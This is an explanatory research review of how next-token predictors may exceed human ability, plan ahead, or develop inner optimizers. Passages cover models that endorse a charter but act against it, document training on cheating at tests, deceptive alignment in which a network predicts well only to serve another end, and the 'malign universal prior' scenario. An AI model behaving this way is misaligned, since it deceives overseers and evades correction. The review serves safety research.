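A character taught through documents can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text that included descriptions of AI dispatchers who follow a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%)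 with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally in conversation.

This fits the view that training examples are evidence about a character, since a few clear examples can outweigh many ambiguous ones. It also shows that asking an assistant about its values may reveal little about how it will act. Baines and colleagues saw something similar with a smaller model. The documents raised its rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. These results are a small example of the dilution that heavy reinforcement learning might cause.

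Jose and Stastny report a different failure of training on documents. Before their model learned to cheat, they trained it on about 200 million tokens of text that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behavior. The model came to describe cheating favorably, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had not read the documents. Misconduct scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and 0.25 to 0.36 without them. Documents did influence the model when they linked cheating to ethical views it had not previously associated with cheating. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can create new associations more easily than override the existing one between cheating and bad character.

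### An AI author the user did not ask for

In these experiments, descriptions of AI in the training text affect how an assistant behaves, at least in simple tests. The effect on realistic tasks varies a great deal with the documents and the later training.

The 2023 worry is about a different situation, in which a user wants a human's work but the model infers that an AI wrote it. In all of these experiments, the models already play an AI, so they have no author to infer. No experiment involves prompting a model for text from the future, or testing whether a prompt written to suggest a human author prevents the problem. In the multiple-choice tests, the models don't have to write anything as a misaligned AI.

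Researchers could test part of this by giving a base model the opening of a research report, varying the date and the difficulty of the problem, and measuring how often the continuation indicates that an AI wrote the report. If this happened more often with later dates and harder problems, that would support the first half of the argument. Whether the imagined AI would be dangerous also depends on the model's abilities. A model that knows misaligned AIs only from human stories may write a villain's speech, which readers would easily recognize, but a more capable predictor might write a plausible report with a flaw that readers miss.

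## Text that is harder to predict than to write

A misaligned author inside a predictor is more dangerous if the predictor can surpass the people whose text it learned from. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that it can. Many people assume otherwise, because a model that learns to imitate human text seems to have no use for abilities that human writers lack. Yudkowsky posted the argument in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

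### Primes, hashes and an actress

Suppose a web page lists numbers in groups of three, with the product of two primes followed by the primes. To write "3233, 53, 61", the author picks 53 and 61 and multiplies them. A predictor sees 3233 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Factoring a four-digit number is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to factor the product of two 300-digit primes on ordinary computers.

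Yudkowsky's second example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. Computing a hash is quick, but with a good hash function, the only known way to get back to the text is to try possible texts until one fits. An author can easily write a page that gives a hash and then the original text, but a predictor has no practical way to work out the text from the hash unless the text is short or easy to guess.

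The results section of a scientific paper is another example. Researchers write it after running the experiment, while a predictor must forecast the findings from the earlier sections alone. A writer may also spend days on a passage that a network has to predict with a few dozen layers of computation per token.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is human error. People make mistakes without trying to, but predicting which mistakes a person will make requires knowing that person very well. An actress with this knowledge could play the person and make the same errors on stage without being equally prone to error herself. In all these examples, predicting the text takes more skill than writing it because the writer has something the predictor lacks, such as an earlier choice, an observation or more time.

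Yudkowsky drew two conclusions. The first is that next-token training keeps rewarding skill beyond the human level, because a model that could factor larger numbers than people can, or better predict the results of experiments, would have a lower loss. The examples establish this. The second is that a model trained on a task so different from being human would probably not think as humans do. This is a guess about which methods training finds, since the loss does not determine the method, as in the example of the clerk's sums.

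### A floor that ignores the cost of computing

The entropy floor depends only on what the preceding text determines, regardless of how much computation it takes to work that out. If a product is followed by its two prime factors, always with the smaller first, the product determines both primes and their entropy is zero. A predictor that cannot factor the product has to spread its probability over an enormous number of candidates, so its loss on the first of two 300-digit primes is about 1,000 bits. It can then get the second by division.

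Lottery results are unpredictable for a different reason. If six numbers are drawn from 49, there are about 14 million possible results, so even a perfect predictor has an expected loss of 23.7 bits on the winning numbers. No amount of computation would reduce this, because the text before the draw does not contain the answer. The 23.7 bits are therefore part of the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, while the 1,000 bits are part of a model's excess over that minimum.

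A perfect predictor of the internet would have to break codes. Web pages that explain RSA, an encryption method that relies on factoring being hard, contain products and their factors. Mathematicians have not proved that factoring or reversing a hash must be hard, but with publicly known methods, the computation required is enough by itself to put the lowest possible loss out of reach. Such pages are rare, so they add very little to a model's average loss.

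Models trained on examples have made limited progress at factoring. O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, trained a diffusion model to recover prime factors from examples, with no number theory built in. Combined with a search over candidate answers, it factored 68-bit numbers, while the previous best learned method reached 56 bits. Standard algorithms factor a 68-bit number in a fraction of a second, and RSA keys usually have at least 2,048 bits. *Searching for Primes* (2026) reports a similar failure with a game equivalent to factoring. A network trained to imitate the winning moves one at a time never completed a solution, although the program generated new examples in every round of training.

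Some text that looks random is easier to predict. A linear congruential generator produces each number by multiplying the previous one by a constant, adding another constant and keeping the remainder after a division. For example, starting from 1, multiplying by 5, adding 3 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 16 gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) tested transformers on sequences from such generators whose constants did not appear in training. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) tested them on a harder family, which also scrambles the output, and found that they could predict several variants from the numbers in the prompt. Programmers use these generators for simulations and games, but not to protect secrets.

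### What a perfect score says about real models

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that predicting text can demand more than human intelligence, but objected that we can infer little about what a system will learn from what the loss rewards. People would also gain from predicting lottery numbers, but they can't. Kulveit added that brains learn partly by predicting sensory input, which, with unlimited resources, would be about as hard a task as predicting the internet. Astral Codex Ten also compares next-token prediction to predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input.

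Kulveit thought the important question was how a system with limited resources uses them. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that listens to someone making up nonsense words and assigns the next one a probability of 20%. Kulveit called such a mind incomprehensibly powerful, and expected a predictor with limited resources to put little effort into nonsense. But the most efficient way to predict the errors people regularly make may be to copy the process that causes them, in which case the predictor would think somewhat as people do.

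In the LessWrong forum discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said the post was a reply to people who say that imitating human text cannot make a model smarter than the text. He agreed that the model's task is not harder than the tasks humans evolved to solve if both had to be solved perfectly. He also endorsed a reader's summary that almost any task, including calculating digits of pi, leaves room for better than human performance. This makes the first conclusion safer but less specific to language models.

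Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted that GPT would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but argued by analogy that this implies little about a model far from the limit. He described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so the game is in one sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games is unremarkable, because random moves would do as well.

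Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting how a human would reason. For example, a model could forecast the end of a news story directly, or it could predict the written reasoning of a person working out how the story will end. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from steps it has copied from people. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models could predict text perfectly, so he considered this a question for experiments.

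### People and models guessing the next word

Models passed people at next-token prediction early. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, collected 18,530 next-token guesses from 60 people on random web pages. People were right 29% of the time and GPT-3, a base model, 56%. Even the smallest model tested, with 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored 26% to 32%.

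People's unfamiliarity with how software cuts text into tokens put them at a disadvantage. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. The researchers also estimated people's loss by asking people to judge which of two tokens came next. The estimated loss was higher than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, though part of the difference may reflect how badly people state probabilities.

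At the time, people wrote much more coherent text than these small models. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor needs the probabilities of all of them, including rare names that take very broad knowledge to predict. The experiment shows that a predictor can exceed people at prediction without matching them at writing, so Yudkowsky's first conclusion holds in practice for prediction. It does not show that the advantage carries over to other tasks.

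### Surprise unlike a reader's

People read more slowly when a word is less expected. Researchers can therefore check whether the words a model gives low probability are the ones that slow human readers down, which bears on Yudkowsky's second conclusion. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) describes how, as models get better at predicting words, their probabilities at first match reading times better, but beyond a certain accuracy the match gets worse. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that this decline appears whether models improve through more parameters or more training data.

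One explanation is that large models predict rare words too well. A model may expect an obscure surname that surprises nearly every reader. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) gives this explanation and another, that larger models underestimate how long people spend on names and overestimate how long they spend on words like "the".

These results concern the models' own surprisal. When the task is to predict what people will do, better models are more accurate, as Binz and colleagues found with responses in psychology experiments. Both findings fit the comparison with the actress, who can foresee another person's mistakes without sharing that person's expectations. They are weaker evidence about the methods models use, because a model could use the same methods as a human reader and still predict text better simply because it was trained on more of it.

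### Forecasting results before publication

Researchers have tested the results-section example fairly directly, using studies whose results were probably not in the models' training text. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as simulated participants who had read different messages, then compared the answers to estimate each message's effect. These forecasts were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, including for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended.

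The model ranked effects better than it judged their size. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology points out that it estimated them at about twice their real size, and that combining its forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. In an earlier test on a single large study, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found in *Can large language models help predict results* that GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

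Results in the natural sciences have been harder to forecast. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% of them correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at recognizing which results they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5% on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models scored about 20% on both. A perfect predictor would be very good at judging its own chances, since the loss rewards accurate probabilities. But Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their chances, and an assistant's stated confidence may differ from its next-token probabilities.

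Evidence from forecasts of AI research is mixed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that a system picked the more successful of two research ideas in 29 of 45 pairs (64.4%), while a majority vote of five experts did so in 22 (48.9%). Using the best expert on each topic would have given 27 correct picks, two fewer than the system.

In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had five models predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning programs (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*). The researchers ran the experiments themselves, so no model could have read the outcomes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases, and its forecasts accounted for 49% of the variation in outcomes. GPT-6 Astra got the direction right in 76% of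 cases. Every model underestimated the size of large changes, the opposite of GPT-4's error in social science. The study did not compare the models with people.

Most of the models in these studies had been through post-training, so the forecasts show what current systems can do but cannot be attributed to next-token prediction alone. Ashokkumar's method is also closer to Christiano's second route than to Yudkowsky's example, because GPT-4 predicted participants' answers and the researchers calculated the result from them.

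### Outplaying the players in the data

Chess gives a cleaner test, because researchers can train a model only on games by players below a chosen rating. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of game records, using datasets whose best players were rated 1000, 1300 and 1500. When the models almost always played their most probable move, the first two reached about 1500, while the third did not play better than the best players in its data. Under the usual rating formula, a 500-point advantage, like the first model's over the best players in its data, corresponds to an expected score of about 95%.

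Zhang and colleagues also proved that an exact predictor could not have done this by sampling its moves in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that each move in the data comes from one of k players, all equally likely in every position. The predictor's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities, so its average result is

R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

which can't exceed the best player's. The result might differ if the earlier moves revealed which player was likely to be stronger, a case that the proof leaves out.

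Always choosing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among three different blunders. Sampling gives the best move 40% of the time, and choosing the likeliest move gives it every time. The vote fails when most players make the same mistake. Choosing the likeliest move helped most in a small number of positions, as one would expect if weak players lose mostly through occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500-rated data were less varied, so there were fewer individual errors to remove. They say the result is not evidence of solutions that a human expert could not find.

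In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, titotal argued that a model trained on human games would learn human chess and lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that the order of the text matters. If game records named the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when given a heading that named its side as the winner.

By Bayes' rule, such a heading weights each move's probability by the chance of winning after it. If people play a strong move 1% of the time and it doubles their chance of winning, the heading raises its probability only to about 2%. But if the move wins 90% of the time and every other move wins 0.1% of the time, its probability rises to 90%. Shlomi's method would therefore work best in positions where only one move wins, but the model would have to recognize that move itself.

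Models trained only to predict games are still well below the best human players. *CHSM8* (2026) describes one trained on 26 million games that plays at a rating of about 1890 without searching ahead, the level of a good club player. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that other networks reach human master strength with almost no search, but by imitating a stronger, slower teacher. To go further, the paper applies reinforcement learning to the network's own games, rewarding results instead of agreement with a teacher's moves.

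### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026, AI models proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades. These proofs go beyond anything in the training text, but the models had also been trained with reinforcement learning and used long written reasoning.

Next-token prediction gives a model little direct incentive to prove an open conjecture. Predicting the list of primes rewards factoring because the author knew the factors and wrote them down. No author had a proof of an open conjecture, so the most likely human text after its statement and the word "Proof" is a mistaken argument. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof whether or not a person would have written it.

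Pretraining probably supplied much of what reinforcement learning then improved, including step-by-step reasoning. This is close to Christiano's idea that models gain ability by predicting human thought. Bansal and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the share of variation that Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for rose from 35% at its lowest reasoning setting to 49% at its highest. But the model's reasoning also comes from post-training. To separate the two contributions, researchers could give a base model and its post-trained version the same unsolved problems, let both write equally long reasoning, and check the proofs by computer.

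## Search and planning inside predictors

People often choose a chess move, prove a theorem or plan a journey by imagining several options and comparing where they lead. If a model gains ability by predicting how such people think, as Christiano suggested, it may have to search through possibilities itself. Whether it would also have goals of its own is a separate question.

### What counts as an inner optimizer

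Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. A chess program that tries out moves and scores the resulting positions is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching.

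Training is also a search through possible weights for ones with a low loss. It usually finds a network that applies learned rules, but it could find one that runs its own search each time it processes an input. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. The term describes how the network computes and does not imply that a small agent has formed inside it.

An inner optimizer's objective can differ from the one that developers trained it on. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would earn the same rewards either way. In a maze with a blue door and some red furniture, an agent that looks for red things would skillfully navigate to the furniture instead of the door.

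The definition of an optimizer concerns a system's internals, so good output alone cannot prove that a network is one. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a particular network qualifies.

### Why a predictor might learn to search

Their main argument compares two ways for training to produce good answers. It can tune rules in advance, or it can build a search procedure that works out an answer when one is needed. Suppose training can do P bits of selection in total, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates, and that there are N kinds of situation, each needing different answers. A search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits to build. The remaining bits go into tuning, spread over all N situations, so each situation gets

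(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search ability takes 10 bits to build. With 5 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each one 200 bits, while putting everything into search gives 100. With 20 kinds, tuning gives only 50 and search still gives 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it explains why they expected search in games like chess, where most games soon reach a position nobody has seen before.

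Search can also save space. A short procedure for finding paths solves every maze, so it can replace a separate list of turns for each one. The people in a predictor's training text pursue many aims, from winning chess games to finding cheap flights. One search procedure plus a brief description of each aim might take up less space than separate rules for each kind of person.

The remaining argument is that people often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts them may need something like their judgment and could reuse it for other purposes. In their 2023 paper on predictive models, Hubinger and colleagues added that a competent predictor can't model the whole world in equal detail and has to choose what to compute. They concluded that it would be an inner optimizer "in some capacity". This is a weak sense of the term, because choosing what to compute does not require any aim beyond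 the next prediction.

Limits on running time restrict how much a predictor can search. In a chess position with 30 legal moves per turn, looking two moves ahead for each side gives 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences. A network with a few dozen layers can't examine them one by one, though it might compare a few promising ones in parallel. It can do more computation over a long text, since later positions can use results computed at earlier ones.

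The arguments make search plausible but do not prove that a perfect predictor needs it, since in principle a gigantic table of positions would predict equally well.

### A simulated planner and a goal of the model's own

A story might describe a father who plays chess with his young daughter and tries to lose without her noticing. To predict his moves, a network might search for mistakes that look natural. In a record of a championship game, it might use the same procedure to search for strong moves. In both cases the objective comes from a character in the text and no longer applies when the document ends. The goals of the personas that assistants are trained to play come from a character in the same way.

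A predictor with its own goal would carry that goal from one document to the next, whether or not any character shared it. If its goal were for White to win, for example, it might overestimate the probability of good moves by White, which would raise its loss whenever White was the father in the story. Training would tend to correct this.

A network might predict accurately only as a means to some other end, which the 2019 paper calls deceptive alignment. Training would not correct such a network, because it could have the same loss as one that only predicts. It could then behave differently after training. The 2023 paper argues that pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce deceptive alignment. Once a network has a good model of the world, the aim of predicting the next token takes very little to specify, so a different goal would make the network little or no simpler. This argument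 is reasonable, but it depends on training favoring simple networks. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that tools for examining networks could address the remaining risk.

### Agents inside the universal predictor

In 2016 Christiano argued that agents inside an ideal predictor's hypotheses could steer its predictions. This predictor uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. Each additional bit of length halves a program's initial weight, and programs lose weight when they predict badly. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so nobody can build this predictor.

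In theory, the universal predictor performs very well. If a program of L bits describes the true source, the universal predictor gives any data at least 2^−L times the probability that this program gives them. Its total surprise is therefore at most L bits more than that program's, however long the data are. With L = 500, the excess over a million tokens averages at most 0.0005 bits per token.

Christiano was concerned about which programs would have the most weight. A short program can simulate a universe with simple physical laws, and intelligent beings might eventually evolve there. The program also needs a rule for reading predictions off that universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of checking a single cell at regular intervals. Beings who suspected that someone was using their universe to make predictions could put the data that the user was about to see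 in such places. Their program would then predict correctly and keep its weight until they chose an important moment to output a false prediction and influence the user's decision.

The beings' program competes with one that simulates the user's universe and reads the data from the user's camera. Specifying one camera on one planet takes many bits. If the beings' program were 20 bits shorter than its competitor, its weight would be about a million times greater. In the comments on the post *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano argued that an advanced civilization could make its messages much easier to locate than an arbitrary camera, and could use many locations at once. Even if the beings had only a 1% probability of trying this, the effect would be equivalent to making their program about 7 bits longer. The critic replied that the beings cannot learn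 from their own universe which location the program reads, so acting on a guess would seldom be worthwhile. The two did not reach agreement.

The limit on total surprise does not rule this out. With L = 500, the limit allows the predictor to give a probability of 1% to about 75 tokens that have a probability of 100% under the true program. A few such errors at the right moments could change a decision.

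It is doubtful that any of this applies to predictors people can build. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the beings could not calculate the universal prior either, and would have to reason about a practical substitute. Practical methods favor fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe before making its first prediction is extremely slow. One reply is that a full simulation may be unnecessary, just as an expert advising a government can guess whose advice it will trust without simulating the whole government. But the speed objection seems decisive for language models, since a network cannot run the history of a universe in a few dozen layers.

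### How short-sighted next-token training is

Pretraining scores each prediction separately, and the text continues as its author wrote it, whatever the model predicted. If a model gives "bland" a high probability after "The food was" and the reviewer wrote "delicious", the model next predicts what follows "The food was delicious". Pretraining therefore doesn't reward a model for steering a text toward something easier to predict.

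But the training does not reward only computations that help with the next token. A network can use its internal state at one position when it predicts later ones, so training also strengthens earlier computations that lower later losses. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this matters. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, the signal that adjusts the weights is

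Σ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, summed over all pairs with i ≤ j

The terms with i < j reward preparation for later tokens. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a method they call myopic training, and compared the resulting networks with ones trained normally.

They first used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, the network received a random number x. It usually had to return x, but with probability p it had to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. With ordinary training, two-layer networks learned to compute each sine as soon as they received the number, even at p = 0.01, when any given sine had only about a 10% chance of being needed. The error at that setting was 0.096 with ordinary training and 1.10 with myopic training, while always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

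The difference was much smaller on ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 64-token passages. The loss was 3.28 nats per token with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens. Myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Most of what helps predict later tokens seems to be a by-product of predicting the current one, and they call these by-products breadcrumbs.

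The gap grew with model size in Pythia base models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further from existing versions. None of these models had post-training, so this is direct evidence that next-token prediction teaches some preparation for later text. The passages were 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for preparing far ahead, so the gap might be larger on longer passages.

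### Learning procedures that run on the prompt

A network might also learn a procedure that itself does some learning. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers learn from examples in a prompt by carrying out gradient descent in their internal activity. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then asks for the partner of 3. Gradient descent can fit the rule y = wx, starting from w = 0. With a step size of 0.2, one step on the squared error gives

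w = 0.2 · (1·2 + 2·4) = 2

so the prediction for 3 is 6. The same prediction can be written as

0.2 · (2·(1·3) + 4·(2·3)) = 6

This is a sum of the earlier answers, 2 and 4, weighted by how the earlier inputs compare with the new one. A simplified form of attention computes such sums, and more layers can take more steps.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on such problems behaved much like gradient descent. In 2023 they extended the work to transformers trained to predict the next element of artificial sequences. These networks had no post-training. Whether they count as inner optimizers is debatable, because their procedure reduces an error but need not compare candidate answers. The error also covers only the examples in the current prompt, so nothing carries over to the next one.

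Networks also learn procedures other than gradient descent for this purpose. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers only to predict the next state in sequences from a set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, and they varied the number of chains.

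When trained on few Markov chains, a network identified which one had produced the sequence and used transition probabilities stored in its weights. When trained on many, it learned to find earlier occurrences of the current state and predict whatever had followed them. If state 3 had occurred five times and state 7 had followed it four times, this method would give state 7 a probability of about 80%. With intermediate numbers of chains, the network learned this general method first and later switched to the stored probabilities, which lowered its training loss but made its predictions worse on new chains.

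The researchers traced the two methods to different circuits by cutting connections one at a time. Recognizing a chain resembles Bayesian tracking of hidden states, while looking up earlier occurrences is closer to counting. Neither method requires searching for the best of several candidates. Finding gradient descent on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about how a large language model learns from its prompt, which may depend on how varied its training data were.

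### Planning a few words ahead

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained Anthropic model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues found an internal feature for "rabbit" that controlled the rhyme. Intervening on such features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

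Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two conditions. A model plans if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Reading a future word from a network's activity is not enough to show planning. A probe could predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model has nothing to plan.

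Researchers tested five post-trained Qwen3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer, "accountant", requires "an" before it. The smallest two models always chose "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases requiring it. In a similar test, models could compute that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

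The models had features for the later word "accountant" before they chose the article. When the researchers set such features to zero, models that had been right became less likely to write "an". Making the features five times as strong made models that had been wrong more likely to write it. The features hardly affected cases that required "a", the more common article. The representation of the later word thus helped determine the earlier one, as the definition requires.

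A perfect predictor would also need information about words that have not appeared yet. Suppose that writers continue the sentence with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 20% and "an auditor" 10%. The correct probability of "an" is then 80%, which depends on the nouns that could follow. If the next word turns out to be "a", the predictor has to drop "accountant" and expect "bookkeeper". An early representation of "accountant" may therefore be an expectation about what the writer will say, rather than a commitment to reach that word.

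Rhymes require looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had the five models complete 985 couplets, and the largest produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers weakened that model's features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another, it switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme often changed too, but the changes did not make it easier to end the line on the new rhyme. In most cases, the model seemed to look back for the rhyme only near the end of the line. The larger models sometimes prepared for short phrases, such as "in the night".

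*What's the plan?* (2026) reports both forward and backward planning, for rhymes and for answers to questions, across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The studies may disagree partly because some define preparation more strictly than others. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. Their advantage over probes at the next position grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the largest, while in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families only the largest model showed a clear advantage. Gemma, Qwen and Llama models all come in base and post-trained versions, so a trend with size alone does not show what pretraining contributes.

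Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason why pretraining might teach little long-range planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, so the model can still predict "accountant" correctly. When reinforcement learning scores a model's own text, a badly chosen word can spoil everything after it, which may train the model to plan more.

### Look-ahead in chess and the difficulty of learning search

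The 2019 paper predicted that a network would need something like a tree search to play chess well without a separate search program. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found partial support for this in the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network represented good moves a few turns ahead, and in some positions its choice of move depended on these representations.

Leela's network learned from games the program played against itself, so it is not a language model trained only to predict the next token. But much of its training consisted of predicting which moves a separate search would prefer, which makes it an example of a network that learned some look-ahead by predicting a process that searches. The finding covers look-ahead of a few moves and does not show that the network compares many lines of play as an ordinary chess program does.

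Search may also be hard for networks to learn. In 2024, Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find paths between connected points. The transformers could learn this when there were few points but had more trouble as the number grew, and adding parameters did not fix this. The 2019 paper had anticipated such a difficulty, because training improves a network in small steps and half of a search procedure may not lower the loss at all.

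### What would show a goal of the model's own

Experiments show that networks trained only to predict the next token prepare some information for later tokens, and that small ones can learn procedures resembling optimization. There is good evidence that models choose earlier words to suit a later one in short phrases, but the clearest cases come from post-trained models. None of these experiments found a base model pursuing a goal across unrelated documents.

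Researchers could look for a preference between outcomes by extending the coin-flip experiment that found one in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but typically none in its base model. They could put the same two outcomes into novels, news reports, game records and conversations, choosing cases where each outcome is equally common in real text. The comparison with real text matters because stories, for example, may favor happy endings, and a good predictor would copy that.

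Suppose a base model gave one outcome 60% in all of these settings. This lean would raise its loss by only about 0.03 bits each time, so training might not remove it if such cases were rare. If researchers then found that editing a single internal representation shifted the lean in every kind of document, that would be strong evidence of a persistent goal. If the lean changed with the characters, imitation would be the better explanation.

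A model that predicted accurately only as a means to another end could pass this test on ordinary text. Researchers would therefore also need to run the test on text the model could recognize as coming from outside its training, such as reports of events after its training data ended.
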